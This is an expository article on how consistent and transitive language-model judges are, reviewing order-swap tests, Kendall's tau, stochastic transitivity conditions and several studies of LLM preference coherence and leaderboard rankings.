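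Most judges are somewhere between this one and a judge that ignores the order completely. Suppose a judge picks A with probability *p*₁ when A comes first and *p*₂ when A comes second. Its answers in the two orders match with probability *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂). Subtracting this from the average agreement on identical repeats in the two orders leaves (*p*₁ − *p*₂)², so

$$\text{order flips} = \text{disagreement on identical repeats} + (p_1 - p_2)^2$$

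Comparing the two rates separates the effect of order from randomness. If a judge changes its answer on 18% of identical repeats and 18% of swaps, the order makes no difference. Swapping is also the more demanding test, because the squared term in the formula can't be negative. A judge that rarely changes its answer after a swap must also be stable on identical repeats, but a judge that is stable on repeats can still change its answer when the items swap places.

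Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran both tests on 17 models. Each model judged every pair three to five times in both orders, at temperature 0. The researchers switched off or limited the models' reasoning where they could. They used 2,391 pairs from MT-Bench and 350 from JudgeBench, which bases its labels on objective correctness instead of human preference. The table shows some of the results.

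| Judge | Test-retest, MT-Bench | Order flips, MT-Bench | Test-retest, JudgeBench | Order flips, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 0.979 | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 0.915 | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 12.7% | 0.896 | 38.0% |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.888 | 18.1% | 0.878 | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 0.974 | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 0.978 | 2.0% |
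| Average of all 17 | 0.944 | 9.9% | 0.913 | 17.3% |

Of all 17 models, Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent when given identical prompts again, on both MT-Bench and JudgeBench. But when the order of the two responses was swapped, it changed its verdict more often than any other model on MT-Bench and second most often on JudgeBench, where the swap changed more than a third of its verdicts. Anyone who had only repeated identical prompts would have considered it the most reliable judge. Claude Opus 4.6 was less consistent on repeated MT-Bench prompts but changed far fewer verdicts after a swap.

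Norman and colleagues describe the test-retest figures as Krippendorff's α, but they look more like uncorrected agreement between runs. Ten of the models, including Claude Opus 4.6, judged each pair three times. When one of three answers differs from the others, a third of the answers miss the majority, and two of the three pairs of runs disagree. Raw disagreement should therefore be about twice the share of answers that miss the majority. The results show this ratio for all ten models. For Claude Opus 4.6 on MT-Bench, the two figures are 4.2% and 2.1%. α would be lower than raw agreement, because it divides the disagreement by the amount expected by chance (*D*<sub>e</sub>), which is at most about two thirds with three possible verdicts.

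We can compare repeats and swaps directly if the figures are raw agreement and Norman and colleagues counted flips between single answers, not majority verdicts. Qwen 3 8B changed only 0.8% of its MT-Bench verdicts on identical repeats, so the order caused nearly all of its 18.9% flips after a swap. Minimax M2.7 flipped almost as often after a swap, but it also changed 11.2% of its verdicts when the prompt stayed the same, so most of its flips would have happened without a swap. For Claude Opus 4.6, the two figures were 4.2% and 3.8%, which gives no sign that order mattered.

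These models look far more stable than those Haldar and Hockenmaier tested, although both studies used MT-Bench. The difference is weak evidence about the models themselves, because one study used a temperature of 0 and limited reasoning, while the other used a temperature of 0.6 and apparently a stricter statistic.

### Comparing whole rankings

A user who wants a queue of patients may care less about individual answers than about whether the queue would look similar if the judge did everything again. The usual measure of similarity between two rankings is Kendall's τ (tau). It counts the pairs of items that both rankings put in the same order (concordant pairs), subtracts those that they put in opposite orders (discordant pairs), and divides by the number of all pairs:

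$$\tau = \frac{\text{concordant pairs} - \text{discordant pairs}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and 0 on average for unrelated rankings. Suppose one run ranks five patients as Ann, Ben, Carla, Dan and Eva, and the next as Ann, Carla, Ben, Eva and Dan. Two of the ten pairs have changed order, so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. The share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, so a τ of 0.9 means that 5% of pairs have changed order. For 500 patients, that is more than 6,000 pairs.

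A ranking can be stable without being coherent. If a judge always picks the first item, its ranking can be stable or unstable, and coherent or incoherent, in any combination, depending on how the researcher orders the items in each prompt.

| Which item the prompt lists first | Circular triplets | τ between two runs |
|---|---|---|
| The one with the lower number, with the same numbering in every run | None | 1 |
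| The one with the lower number, with a new random numbering in every run | None | About 0 |
| A random one, with the same choice in every run | About 25% | 1 |
| A random one, with a new choice in every run | About 25% | About 0 |

Pokharel and colleagues classify ranking methods by the same two dimensions, which they call intra-run consistency (measured with ζ) and inter-run variance (measured with τ). Their example of a coherent but unstable method is the random shuffle described earlier. Their example of a stable but incoherent method always outputs the same final ranking, even though its pairwise answers contain a fixed set of cycles.

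A language model that sees one pair at a time can't easily form a new ranking for each run, but the researcher's numbering can impose one, as the second row of the table shows. Pokharel and colleagues recommend collecting more comparisons when ζ is high and τ is low, on the grounds that the answers are good but too few. More comparisons would not help if the judge follows a new random ranking in every run. Repeating some of the same pairs in both runs would show whether the problem is too few comparisons or a ranking that changes between runs.

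The two measures often move together. In simulations with a Bradley–Terry judge, Pokharel and colleagues found that τ was higher when ζ was higher, but that it also depended on the number of items. At a ζ of 0.5, τ was about 0.55 for 20 items and 0.79 for 100, because each item in the larger set took part in more comparisons and random errors had more chance to cancel out.

### Three models ranking households and patients

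Pokharel and colleagues then measured both in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 3, a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and Qwen 2.5. The results below are for sets of several hundred people, where each run covered a random 40% of pairs. They turned the answers into a ranking with Rank Centrality, which models a walk that tends to move from losers to winners and ranks people by how often the walk visits them.

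| People ranked | Llama: ζ | Llama: τ | DeepSeek: ζ | DeepSeek: τ | Qwen: ζ | Qwen: τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 emergency patients | 0.900 | 0.895 | 0.839 | 0.896 | 0.819 | 0.897 |
| 561 young people needing housing | 0.917 | 0.923 | 0.851 | 0.887 | 0.839 | 0.925 |
| 698 families needing housing | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.815 | 0.885 | 0.793 | 0.930 |

Llama had the highest ζ and Qwen the highest τ in every set, including a fourth set of 325 single adults. Pokharel and colleagues conclude that choosing a model by only one of these measures can be misleading.

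The evidence for Llama's lead in ζ is much stronger than the evidence for Qwen's lead in τ. Each model's ζ differed by no more than 0.01 between its two runs, while Llama led by at least 0.05 in the sets shown here. Among emergency patients, Llama's ζ corresponds to a violation rate of about 2.5%, compared with 4.5% for Qwen. But the three models' τ values for these patients differ by at most 0.003, and each comes from a single pair of runs. Qwen's lead over Llama in τ among young people is just as small. The families are the clearest case where a model with more cycles produced a more stable ranking.

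It is also unclear how much of the instability comes from the models. Each run drew its own 40% of pairs, so only about 16% of all pairs appeared in both runs. Even a judge whose answers never changed would produce two somewhat different rankings. Pokharel and colleagues show this in a simulation with 30 items, in which the answers stayed fixed and only the selection of pairs varied. τ was about 0.55 when each run used 20% of the pairs and reached 1 when both used all of them.

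We can estimate the size of this effect for the 500 patients. Suppose a judge has a fixed and perfectly transitive answer to every pair, and we rank patients by the share of their comparisons they won. With a different 40% of pairs in each run, τ would be only about 0.93. A judge with no inconsistency of any kind would thus already show about two thirds of the gap between the observed 0.90 and a perfect score. (Pokharel and colleagues used a different ranking method, but in their simulations the choice of method made almost no difference.)

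Identical repeats would measure a model's stability more directly. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had two of the same models rate each response three times. Llama 3 gave the same rating all three times for 97.3% of responses and Qwen 2.5 for 92.3%, although Qwen had the higher τ in the ranking experiment. Rating single responses is a different task from comparing patients, so this doesn't show that Llama was the more stable judge in the ranking experiment, but it suggests that Qwen's higher τ may not come from steadier answers.

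### Does the number of items matter?

Drawing smaller sets at random is enough to keep the expected violation rate constant, for the reason given in the discussion of ζ. In the simulation by Pokharel and colleagues, neighbouring items differ in score by 0.3. If the simulated judge compares ten neighbouring items, about 15% of the triplets are circular on average, and if it compares 30, about 4%. But if we draw ten of those 30 items at random, the expected rate is still about 4%. Pokharel and colleagues lengthened the scale in the simulation but drew random subsets of the real data, so the contrast they report comes at least partly from this difference in design.

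Drawing random subsets also affects τ, which rose with the number of patients for all three models. A patient in a random subset of 50 took part in about 20 comparisons per run, compared with about 200 in the full set of 500. Almost any judge that isn't just guessing would produce more stable rankings with that many more comparisons.

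## Telling noise from real intransitivity

A judge that follows one true ordering can still produce cycles, because noise sometimes makes it pick the wrong item. Take a judge that fits the Bradley–Terry model and three patients whose scores are 0.4 apart, so that A has 0.8, B has 0.4 and C has 0. The judge picks A over B 59.9% of the time and B over C equally often. A and C differ by 0.8, so it picks A over C 69.0% of the time. If the three answers are independent, they can form a cycle in two ways:

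$$P(A \text{ over } B,\ B \text{ over } C,\ C \text{ over } A) = 0.599 \times 0.599 \times 0.310 \approx 0.111$$

$$P(B \text{ over } A,\ C \text{ over } B,\ A \text{ over } C) = 0.401 \times 0.401 \times 0.690 \approx 0.111$$

The two kinds of cycle together have a probability of 22%, not far below the 25% for a judge that picks at random. If neighbouring scores are 3 apart, the judge picks the better of two neighbours 95.26% of the time and A over C 99.75% of the time. Each kind of cycle then has a probability of about 0.22%, for a total of 0.45%.

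It is no accident that the two directions are equally likely. If we write *a* for $e^{s_A}$, and *b* and *c* likewise, the judge picks A over B with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). Multiplying the three probabilities for either direction gives the same fraction, so

$$P(\text{cycle}) = \frac{2abc}{(a+b)(b+c)(a+c)}$$

This is largest when the three scores are equal, where it is 25%.

Repeating the comparisons reduces the number of cycles caused by noise. If the judge answers each question about the patients 0.4 apart 20 times and we keep only the majority answers, the chance of a cycle falls from 22% to about 3%. Setting the temperature to 0 reduces it further for a model that states its verdict immediately, because the model then always gives its more likely answer. But 3% of the close triplets in a large set is still many cycles, and a majority of 11 to 9 is weak evidence of a preference. To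 separate noise from real intransitivity, we need to estimate the choice probabilities and know which combinations of them a transitive judge can have.

### Conditions on choice probabilities

Write P(AB) for the probability that the judge picks A over B. Weak stochastic transitivity applies the ordinary definition of transitivity to the judge's more likely choices:

$$P(AB) \ge \tfrac12 \ \text{ and } \ P(BC) \ge \tfrac12 \quad \Rightarrow \quad P(AC) \ge \tfrac12$$

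As Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, explain, this holds exactly when we can give every item a number such that the judge picks the item with the higher number at least half the time. The condition ignores how strongly the judge favours one item. Strong stochastic transitivity does not. Under the same two assumptions, it requires that

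$$P(AC) \ge \max\{P(AB),\, P(BC)\}$$

A Bradley–Terry judge always satisfies the strong form, because the scores of A and C are at least as far apart as those of A and B or B and C. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), a paper on random choice, describes the strong form as expected when choice probabilities reflect only the items' positions on one scale. Choice probabilities meet this condition if the judge adds independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) noise to the items' scores, meaning that each item gets its own draw from the same distribution, and picks the item with the higher total.

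A judge with one true ordering and independent noise can still violate the strong form if the noise is not identically distributed. Suppose patients A and B have clear notes, but C's notes are so garbled that the judge's impression of C varies a lot. Their scores are 2, 1 and 0, and the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5 for A and B and 3 for C. The judge then picks A over B 92% of the time, B over C 63% of the time and A over C 74% of the time. This violates the strong form because 74% is less than 92%. It satisfies moderate stochastic transitivity, which only requires P(AC) to be at least as large as the smaller of the other two probabilities. Independent normal noise can never violate the moderate form, however much its size varies between items.

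A different idea is that the judge has several rankings and draws one of them at random for each question. Suppose it draws a ranking with A above B 90% of the time, and one with B above C 90% of the time. At most 10% of draws lack the first property and at most 10% lack the second, so at least 80% have both, and these must put A above C. In general, a mixture of orderings requires that

$$P(AB) + P(BC) - P(AC) \le 1$$

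for any three items, in whatever order we label them. For sets of up to five items, choice probabilities that satisfy all these inequalities always fit some mixture. Larger sets have to satisfy further inequalities, as Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, note.

Noise around a single ordering is a special case of this model. Each time a Bradley–Terry judge adds noise to its scores, the noisy scores order the items, so the judge is in effect drawing a ranking. Wasson and colleagues therefore call the mixture the general random utility model. It allows any distribution of scores, including those with noise correlated between items.

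A judge that picks at random from a mixture of transitive rankings can still violate weak stochastic transitivity. Suppose it uses the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB with equal probability. Two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, so the judge's more likely choices form a cycle. This is the voting paradox that the French philosopher Condorcet described in 1785, with rankings in place of voters. Conversely, some probabilities satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but can't come from any mixture of rankings. An example is a judge that prefers A to B with probability 0.9, B to C with probability 0.9, and A to C with probability 0.6. In any mixture, the first two probabilities minus the third can be at most 1, but here 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2.

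| Judge | P(AB) | P(BC) | P(AC) | Weak | Strong | Mixture | Cycles in single answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips coins | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 25% |
| Bradley–Terry, scores 0.4 apart | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.69 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 22% |
| Bradley–Terry, scores 3 apart | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.998 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.45% |
| One ordering, C's score very noisy | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.74 | Yes | No | Yes | 17% |
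| Three equally likely rankings | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | No | No | Yes | 33% |
| One weak preference | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | Yes | No | No | 33% |
| Firm cycle | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | No | No | No | 73% |

The last column assumes independent answers, with a new ranking drawn for each question. Single answers prove little because the judge with three rankings and the judge with one weak preference both produce cycles a third of the time, for opposite reasons.

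A judge whose violation rate is clearly above 25% is not just adding i.i.d. noise to one ordering. When each pair is judged once, the chance of a cycle is P(AB)P(BC) + P(AC)[1 − P(AB) − P(BC)], which falls as P(AC) rises. If the strong form holds, P(AC) is at least *x*, the larger of the other two probabilities. The chance of a cycle is then at most *x*(1 − *x*), which never exceeds 25%. A lower violation rate is compatible with both noise and real intransitivity.

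The coin-flipper passes all three tests because they check whether choice probabilities are consistent with each other, not whether the judge has firm preferences, or any at all.

### Tversky's gambles, for students and for Llama

Psychologists argued over these conditions long before anyone applied them to language models. Tversky's 1969 experiment used gambles such as these five:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
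|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

He showed each chance of winning as a sector of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. A student who ignores such small differences, like the employer who ignored small gaps in IQ, will choose by the prize and prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to E. The same student may well prefer E to A, because the difference between their chances is easier to see. Some students chose this way in most of their repeated comparisons, which violates weak stochastic transitivity.

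The psychologists Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober challenged this reading in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). A student who cares more about the prize at one moment and more about the chance at another could show a majority cycle without ever having had an intransitive preference. They therefore tested the mixture model instead, and found few violations in people's choices once they allowed for sampling error. Song and colleagues' calculations for five items show that this test is stricter: only about 5% of all possible combinations of choice probabilities fit a mixture, while about 12% satisfy weak stochastic transitivity.

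Song and colleagues, including Davis-Stober, later applied both tests to ten of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. Five were base models, trained only to predict text, and five were chat or instruct models, trained further to follow instructions. The researchers used five sets of five gambles, three from Tversky and two from a later study. They gave each model every pair within a set, in both orders and in six formats, which differed in how the prompt wrote the prize and whether it gave the chance as a fraction or a percentage. They ran each prompt with ten random seeds, for a total of 60,000 choices, or 20 per model for each pair in each format.

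To allow for sampling error, Song and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses. Here, the first hypothesis was that the choice probabilities satisfy a condition, and the second was that they can take any values. They counted a Bayes factor below 0.316 as substantial evidence against the condition. Testing two conditions for ten models, five sets and six formats gave 600 Bayes factors, and only 11 fell below the threshold. Ten of these were violations of the mixture model, and one was a violation of weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 came from chat or instruct models, including seven from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six came from the format with a percentage and a dollar sign, although it contained the same information as the other formats.

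The base models consistently fitted the mixture model best, but this is weaker evidence for coherent preferences than it looks. A model that always answered "Gamble 1" would pick each gamble exactly half the time once both orders are combined, and that would count as clear evidence for the mixture model. Answering at random would produce the same pattern. Some of the base models wrote irrelevant text in early trials, so Song and colleagues restricted all of them to a single token. The training that turns a base model into a chat model may only have made the answers decisive enough to produce violations, without making preferences less coherent.

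Unlike Tversky's experiment, this one gave the chances as numbers, which probably made cycles less likely because a model could easily compare 8/24 with 7/24. If the paper's list of gambles is accurate, one of the sets attributed to Tversky also contains two gambles that each offer a lower chance of winning and a smaller prize than a third gamble, which makes a cycle unlikely.

### Models that reason before answering

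The Llama models had no opportunity to reason. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) compared models with and without reasoning on four axioms of rational choice, including transitivity. They asked about all three pairs in each triplet and calculated the share of triplets without a conflict. In one triplet, the options were to tell a lie that saves a life, tell the truth, which leads to a death, or stay silent, which also leads to a death. Across several model families, models that reasoned first complied with the axioms more often.

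One reason may be that reasoning leads a model to calculate. Tak and colleagues found that reasoning models tended to choose the gamble with the higher expected value without being told to. A model that does this for Tversky's gambles will rank them E, D, C, B, A and cannot produce a cycle, because it reduces each gamble to one number. There is no such formula for comparing jokes or judging moral dilemmas.

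The test relies on single answers at temperature 0, which don't show how close a decision was. If a model answers immediately, a cycle violates weak stochastic transitivity, at least for that wording and order, but the violation may be tiny. If a model reasons first, one answer doesn't show which choice is more likely, because different reasoning could have led to the other choice. So if models that reason comply better in this test, reasoning may make their preferences more transitive, or it may only make close decisions rarer.

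### One noisy scale or several orderings

Much work on what language models value assumes that each model has a single scale. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models which of two states of the world they would prefer, using a set of 500 outcomes that included receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid hitting the Earth. They typically asked each question ten times at a temperature of 1 and combined the answers from both orders. To these choices they fitted a version of Thurstone's model, in which each outcome has a normally distributed utility with its own mean μ and variance σ²:

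$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately for more capable models. Cycles also became rarer, with a probability below 1% for the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

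They also found that larger models choose more decisively, which alone would make cycles rarer. For three equally spaced items, a Bradley–Terry judge's cycle rate falls from 22% to 0.45% as the distance between neighbours' scores grows from 0.4 to 3, even though its ordering stays the same. The rate drops below 1% once neighbours are about 2.6 apart, where the judge picks the better one 93% of the time. So the fall in cycles alone does not show that larger models have better-ordered preferences rather than firmer ones. The predictive accuracy is better evidence for a single ordering, but it only measures whether the utilities predict which outcome a model favours, not by how much, so it does not test strong stochastic transitivity.

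Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue against describing a model's preferences with a single scale. They gave seven open models four tasks with 50 items each. Two were factual: which of two American cities has more people, and which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life. The other two were which of two jokes is funnier, and which of two people to sacrifice when a car is out of control. The last was based on the Moral Machine, an online experiment that put such dilemmas to the public. The models judged all 1,225 pairs in each task repeatedly, in both orders and with four prompts, and the two items were labelled with random letters. Several of the models, including a version of DeepSeek-R1, reasoned before answering.

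Their statistic measures how far the choice probabilities fall short of strong stochastic transitivity. They sort the items by average win rate, take every triplet *i*, *j*, *k* in that order, and average the shortfall over the set *T* of all triplets:

$$D = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{(i,j,k) \in T} \max\big(\max(p_{ij},\, p_{jk}) - p_{ik},\ 0\big)$$

A triplet with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 adds 0.3 to the sum, and one that satisfies the strong form adds nothing. Sampling error also produces shortfalls, so Chawla and colleagues estimated how large *D* would be for a judge with one scale. They fitted a curve in which the probability of picking an item never falls as its lead in average win rate grows, and simulated 1,000 data sets from it. The observed *D* was significantly larger than the simulated values in nearly all cases. This held when they analysed each combination of prompt and order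 separately, so the violations do not come only from mixing prompts.

They then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models, each with its own scores and its own share of random answers. They measured how many orderings a model uses by calculating an effective number of components, $\exp(-\sum_k \pi_k \log \pi_k)$, where $\pi_k$ is the weight of component $k$. Two equal components count as 2, and a small one adds less than 1. For example, people's answers to the moral dilemmas split into three components with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, which gives 2.57. Answers in the largest component tend to spare children and pregnant women, and those in the second largest tend to spare doctors and executives.

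The table shows the effective number of components for three of the tasks. It also shows the excess of *D* over the simulated value, in percentage points, for a typical combination of prompt and order. An asterisk marks fits that Chawla and colleagues flag as unreliable.

| Model | Moral: components | Moral: excess | Jokes: components | Jokes: excess | Cities: components | Cities: excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
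| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 7.8 | 1.64* | 2.4 | 2.99 | 1.7 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.6 | 2.00 | 1.2 | 2.18 | 1.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 8.6 | 1.00 | 2.8 | 1.00 | 2.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.3 | 3.12 | 1.1 | 1.00 | 1.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 9.2 | 3.49* | 5.8 | 4.86 | 6.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 3.9 | 1.88 | 3.8 | 3.03 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 8.6 | 1.00 | 1.7 | 1.11 | 0.02 |

Most of the violations were small, though the moral dilemmas produced larger ones. Qwen 3.6's judgments fit a single scale almost perfectly when it compared cities, but their fit was among the worst on the moral dilemmas, so a model's coherence on one question doesn't reliably predict its coherence on another.

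The two measures do not always agree. One component is enough to fit Gemma 4's answers about cities and moral dilemmas, and Gemma 3's about cities and jokes, yet all four sets of answers violate the strong form by more than sampling error explains. According to the fitted model, several orderings cannot be the cause of these violations. The highest component counts are also uncertain, because the fit was limited to five components. In tests on simulated data, Chawla and colleagues recovered up to four components well but five less reliably.

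The more direct evidence for several orderings comes from predicting held-out choices. Chawla and colleagues removed all the answers for a fifth of the pairs, fitted the models to the rest, and predicted the missing choice probabilities, repeating this until each fifth had been held out once. In most cases, the mixture predicted at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model, with or without an allowance for random answers. The improvement was largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives. It was small or absent for jokes and cities, even though the fitted mixtures had two or more components for several language models on those tasks.

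What the components mean depends on the task. In moral questions Chawla and colleagues see different systems of value, and in factual ones "structured confusion" about particular items. Their clearest example is Denver, the 19th largest American city. DeepSeek-R1's dominant component put it 41st out of 50, but two others, with a combined weight of 41%, put it third. Triplets that included Denver violated the strong form 13.8% of the time, compared with an average of 5.7% for all triplets. (An appendix gives an overall rate of 42% for the same model and task, without explaining the difference.)

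For example, suppose the model always ranks two cities, X and Z, between third and 41st place, with X above Z. It picks X over Z every time, but picks either of them over Denver only about 59% of the time. This violates the strong form, which would require it to pick X over Denver every time as well.

But a single scale with one very noisy item would do the same, as in the garbled-notes example, with Denver in the place of patient C. The model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted allows for this by giving each outcome its own variance. Chawla and colleagues describe that model as assuming i.i.d. noise and state that all random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Models with i.i.d. noise do satisfy it, but other random utility models, including this one, need not. Their test therefore counts against a single Bradley–Terry scale, but not necessarily against a single scale whose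 noise varies between items. They also did not include a model of the second kind in the prediction contest, where it would have been the most relevant competitor.

Violations of weak stochastic transitivity would be harder to explain with a single scale, because independent normal noise of any size cannot produce them. In one example from Chawla and colleagues, GPT-OSS tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. With 19,600 triplets in each task, some such cycles will appear by chance, so the important figure is the number of cycles beyond those expected by chance.

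Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot distinguish several orderings from noise that is correlated between items. They also have not confirmed the components independently, for example by checking whether a model's written reasoning differs between them. They claim only that a model behaves as if it drew from several orderings, not that those orderings exist inside it.

Wasson and colleagues tested the mixture idea more strictly by asking whether any set of orderings could produce a model's choices. They asked five models, with reasoning switched off, which of two moral violations was worse. Each set of questions compared violations of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness and care for others' physical well-being. Six sets of differing severity, each in two orders, gave 60 sets of choice probabilities across the five models. The researchers read the probabilities of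 the tokens "1" and "2" directly from the models, so they did not have to estimate them from repeated answers.

Weak stochastic transitivity held in 36 of the 60 sets, but only 13 fitted a mixture of any kind. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets satisfying weak stochastic transitivity and 5 fitting a mixture. In just 8 of the 60 sets, 6 of them GPT-5.2's, the model followed one ranking with a probability of at least 90% on every pair.

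This is in tension with the argument of Chawla and colleagues, since a mixture of Bradley–Terry models is itself a mixture of orderings and cannot reproduce choice probabilities that no mixture of orderings fits. The findings are still compatible, because a mixture can predict better than a single scale and still be wrong. The two studies also used different models and questions.

The 36 out of 60 that Wasson and colleagues report is a sign of considerable structure, because if the more likely choice in each pair of seven items were picked at random, the choices would form a ranking only 0.24% of the time. Their count of mixture condition failures is harder to interpret, because decisive judges can easily fail the condition. Probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.95 violate it, since 0.99 + 0.99 − 0.95 = 1.03, which is above the limit of 1, but few people would call such a judge incoherent. The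 count doesn't show how many failures were of this harmless kind.

The order of the two violations in the prompt is a more serious problem. In 26 of 30 cases, swapping them changed the ranking or the set of violations. One of Grok's rankings almost reversed, with physical harm falling from the worst violation to the second least bad.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets, however, four of the five models satisfied both weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture model, and their rankings were nearly the same. Gemini's averages fitted a mixture even though none of its 12 sets did. If a judge has a firm cycle in one set and the opposite cycle in another, the averages are all 0.5, which passes every test in this section. Averaging can also turn transitive rankings into a majority cycle, as the voting paradox shows. But if every set fits a mixture,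 the averages will too, because an average of mixtures is also a mixture. The mixture test is therefore especially easy to pass with pooled data.

Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over the two orders, and they defend doing so. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. In both orders, it chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. They infer that the model expresses indifference by always answering "A" when it has to choose, so a probability of 0.5 describes its preference correctly. Averaging the orders also made their utilities predict held-out choices better. The indifference explanation is convincing for pairs like $3,000 and a car, but it fits less well when reversing the order changes a whole ranking, as it did for Grok. A model that was indifferent only within a few close pairs would keep the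 rest of its ranking.

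## What produces violations in language models

### Close pairs

Judges contradict themselves most often when comparing items that are nearly equal. Xu, Ruis and colleagues studied this in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) using AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model judges how well other models follow 805 instructions. Their judges were two older OpenAI models, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, at temperature 0. They showed the judge each pair of responses in both orders and averaged its preference probabilities across the two. They chose four triplets of models and counted the instructions on which the judge's preferences among the three responses were intransitive.

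| Models in the triplet | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Each far ahead of the next | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| First far ahead, second and third close | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| First and second close, third far behind | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| Each close to the next | 8.5% | 20.9% |

With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the number of intransitive instructions rose from 32 when the models were far apart to 68 when they were close. Each row describes only one triplet, but Xu and colleagues found the same pattern across all triplets of the 20 models in their study. The real effect of closeness is probably larger than it appears in the table, because the gap between two models' averages can be very different from the gap in quality between their responses to a particular instruction.

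GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate of transitivity violations was not far from the 25% expected of a coin-flipping judge, whichever models it compared. For more than 96% of instructions, swapping the order of the responses changed at least one of its three preferences. Many of its preferences were close to 50% when averaged over the two orders, so a tiny difference decided the winner.

Asking the judge again would not have removed most of these cycles, because the researchers used its probabilities instead of drawing answers at random. But a fixed answer can still contain something like noise. For example, a weakness in one response may stand out only next to a particular rival. This effect is the same each time the judge sees that pair but varies between pairs, and it changes the winner only if the two responses are close. Xu and colleagues suggest instead that the judge may apply different criteria to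 different pairs of similar responses, as in rock, paper, scissors, but their data fit either explanation.

### How the baseline changes a leaderboard

AlpacaEval ranks models by how often they beat a fixed baseline model, GPT-4-Turbo. To find out how much the baseline matters, Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn. Only four models had the same position in all 20 rankings. On average, 61% of the models had the same position in a given pair of rankings. They conclude that intransitive judgments make the ranking depend on the baseline.

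However, the baseline can matter even if the judge is perfectly transitive. Suppose it ranks four models, from best to worst, A, C, B, D on a coding task and B, D, A, C on a writing task. Against C, A wins both tasks and B wins one. Against D, B wins both and A wins one. So A scores higher than B when C is the baseline, but lower when D is. The models' different strengths on the two tasks are enough to cause this reversal, even though the judge's answers on each task fit a ranking.

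Xu and colleagues found no cycles in the 20 models' overall win rates when they averaged both orders, so those win rates satisfied weak stochastic transitivity. The win rates can't have satisfied the strong form, because then every baseline would have given the same ranking, apart from ties.

Their alternative is a round robin, in which every model competes with every other and a Bradley–Terry model turns the results into scores. They compared the resulting ranking with that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of anonymous responses. Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.863, compared with 0.821 for AlpacaEval. The 20 models form 190 pairs, of which the round robin ordered 13 differently from Chatbot Arena and AlpacaEval ordered 17 differently. Both results include a correction for the judge's preference for long responses, which made a bigger difference than the round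 robin did. Without the correction, the round robin ordered 30 pairs differently and AlpacaEval 35.

The gain also may not come from avoiding intransitivity, because a round robin collects about ten times as many comparisons. Xu and colleagues propose a tournament with fewer comparisons, in which a new model faces only opponents near its own level, about five on a leaderboard of 20. It matched the human ranking nearly as well as the round robin did.

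### Ties

A judge that may declare a tie can violate transitivity in three ways.

| Pattern | A or B? | B or C? | A or C? | Can small differences explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cycle | A | B | C | No |
| Two strict choices and a tie | A | B | Tie | No |
| Two ties and a strict choice | Tie | Tie | A | Yes |

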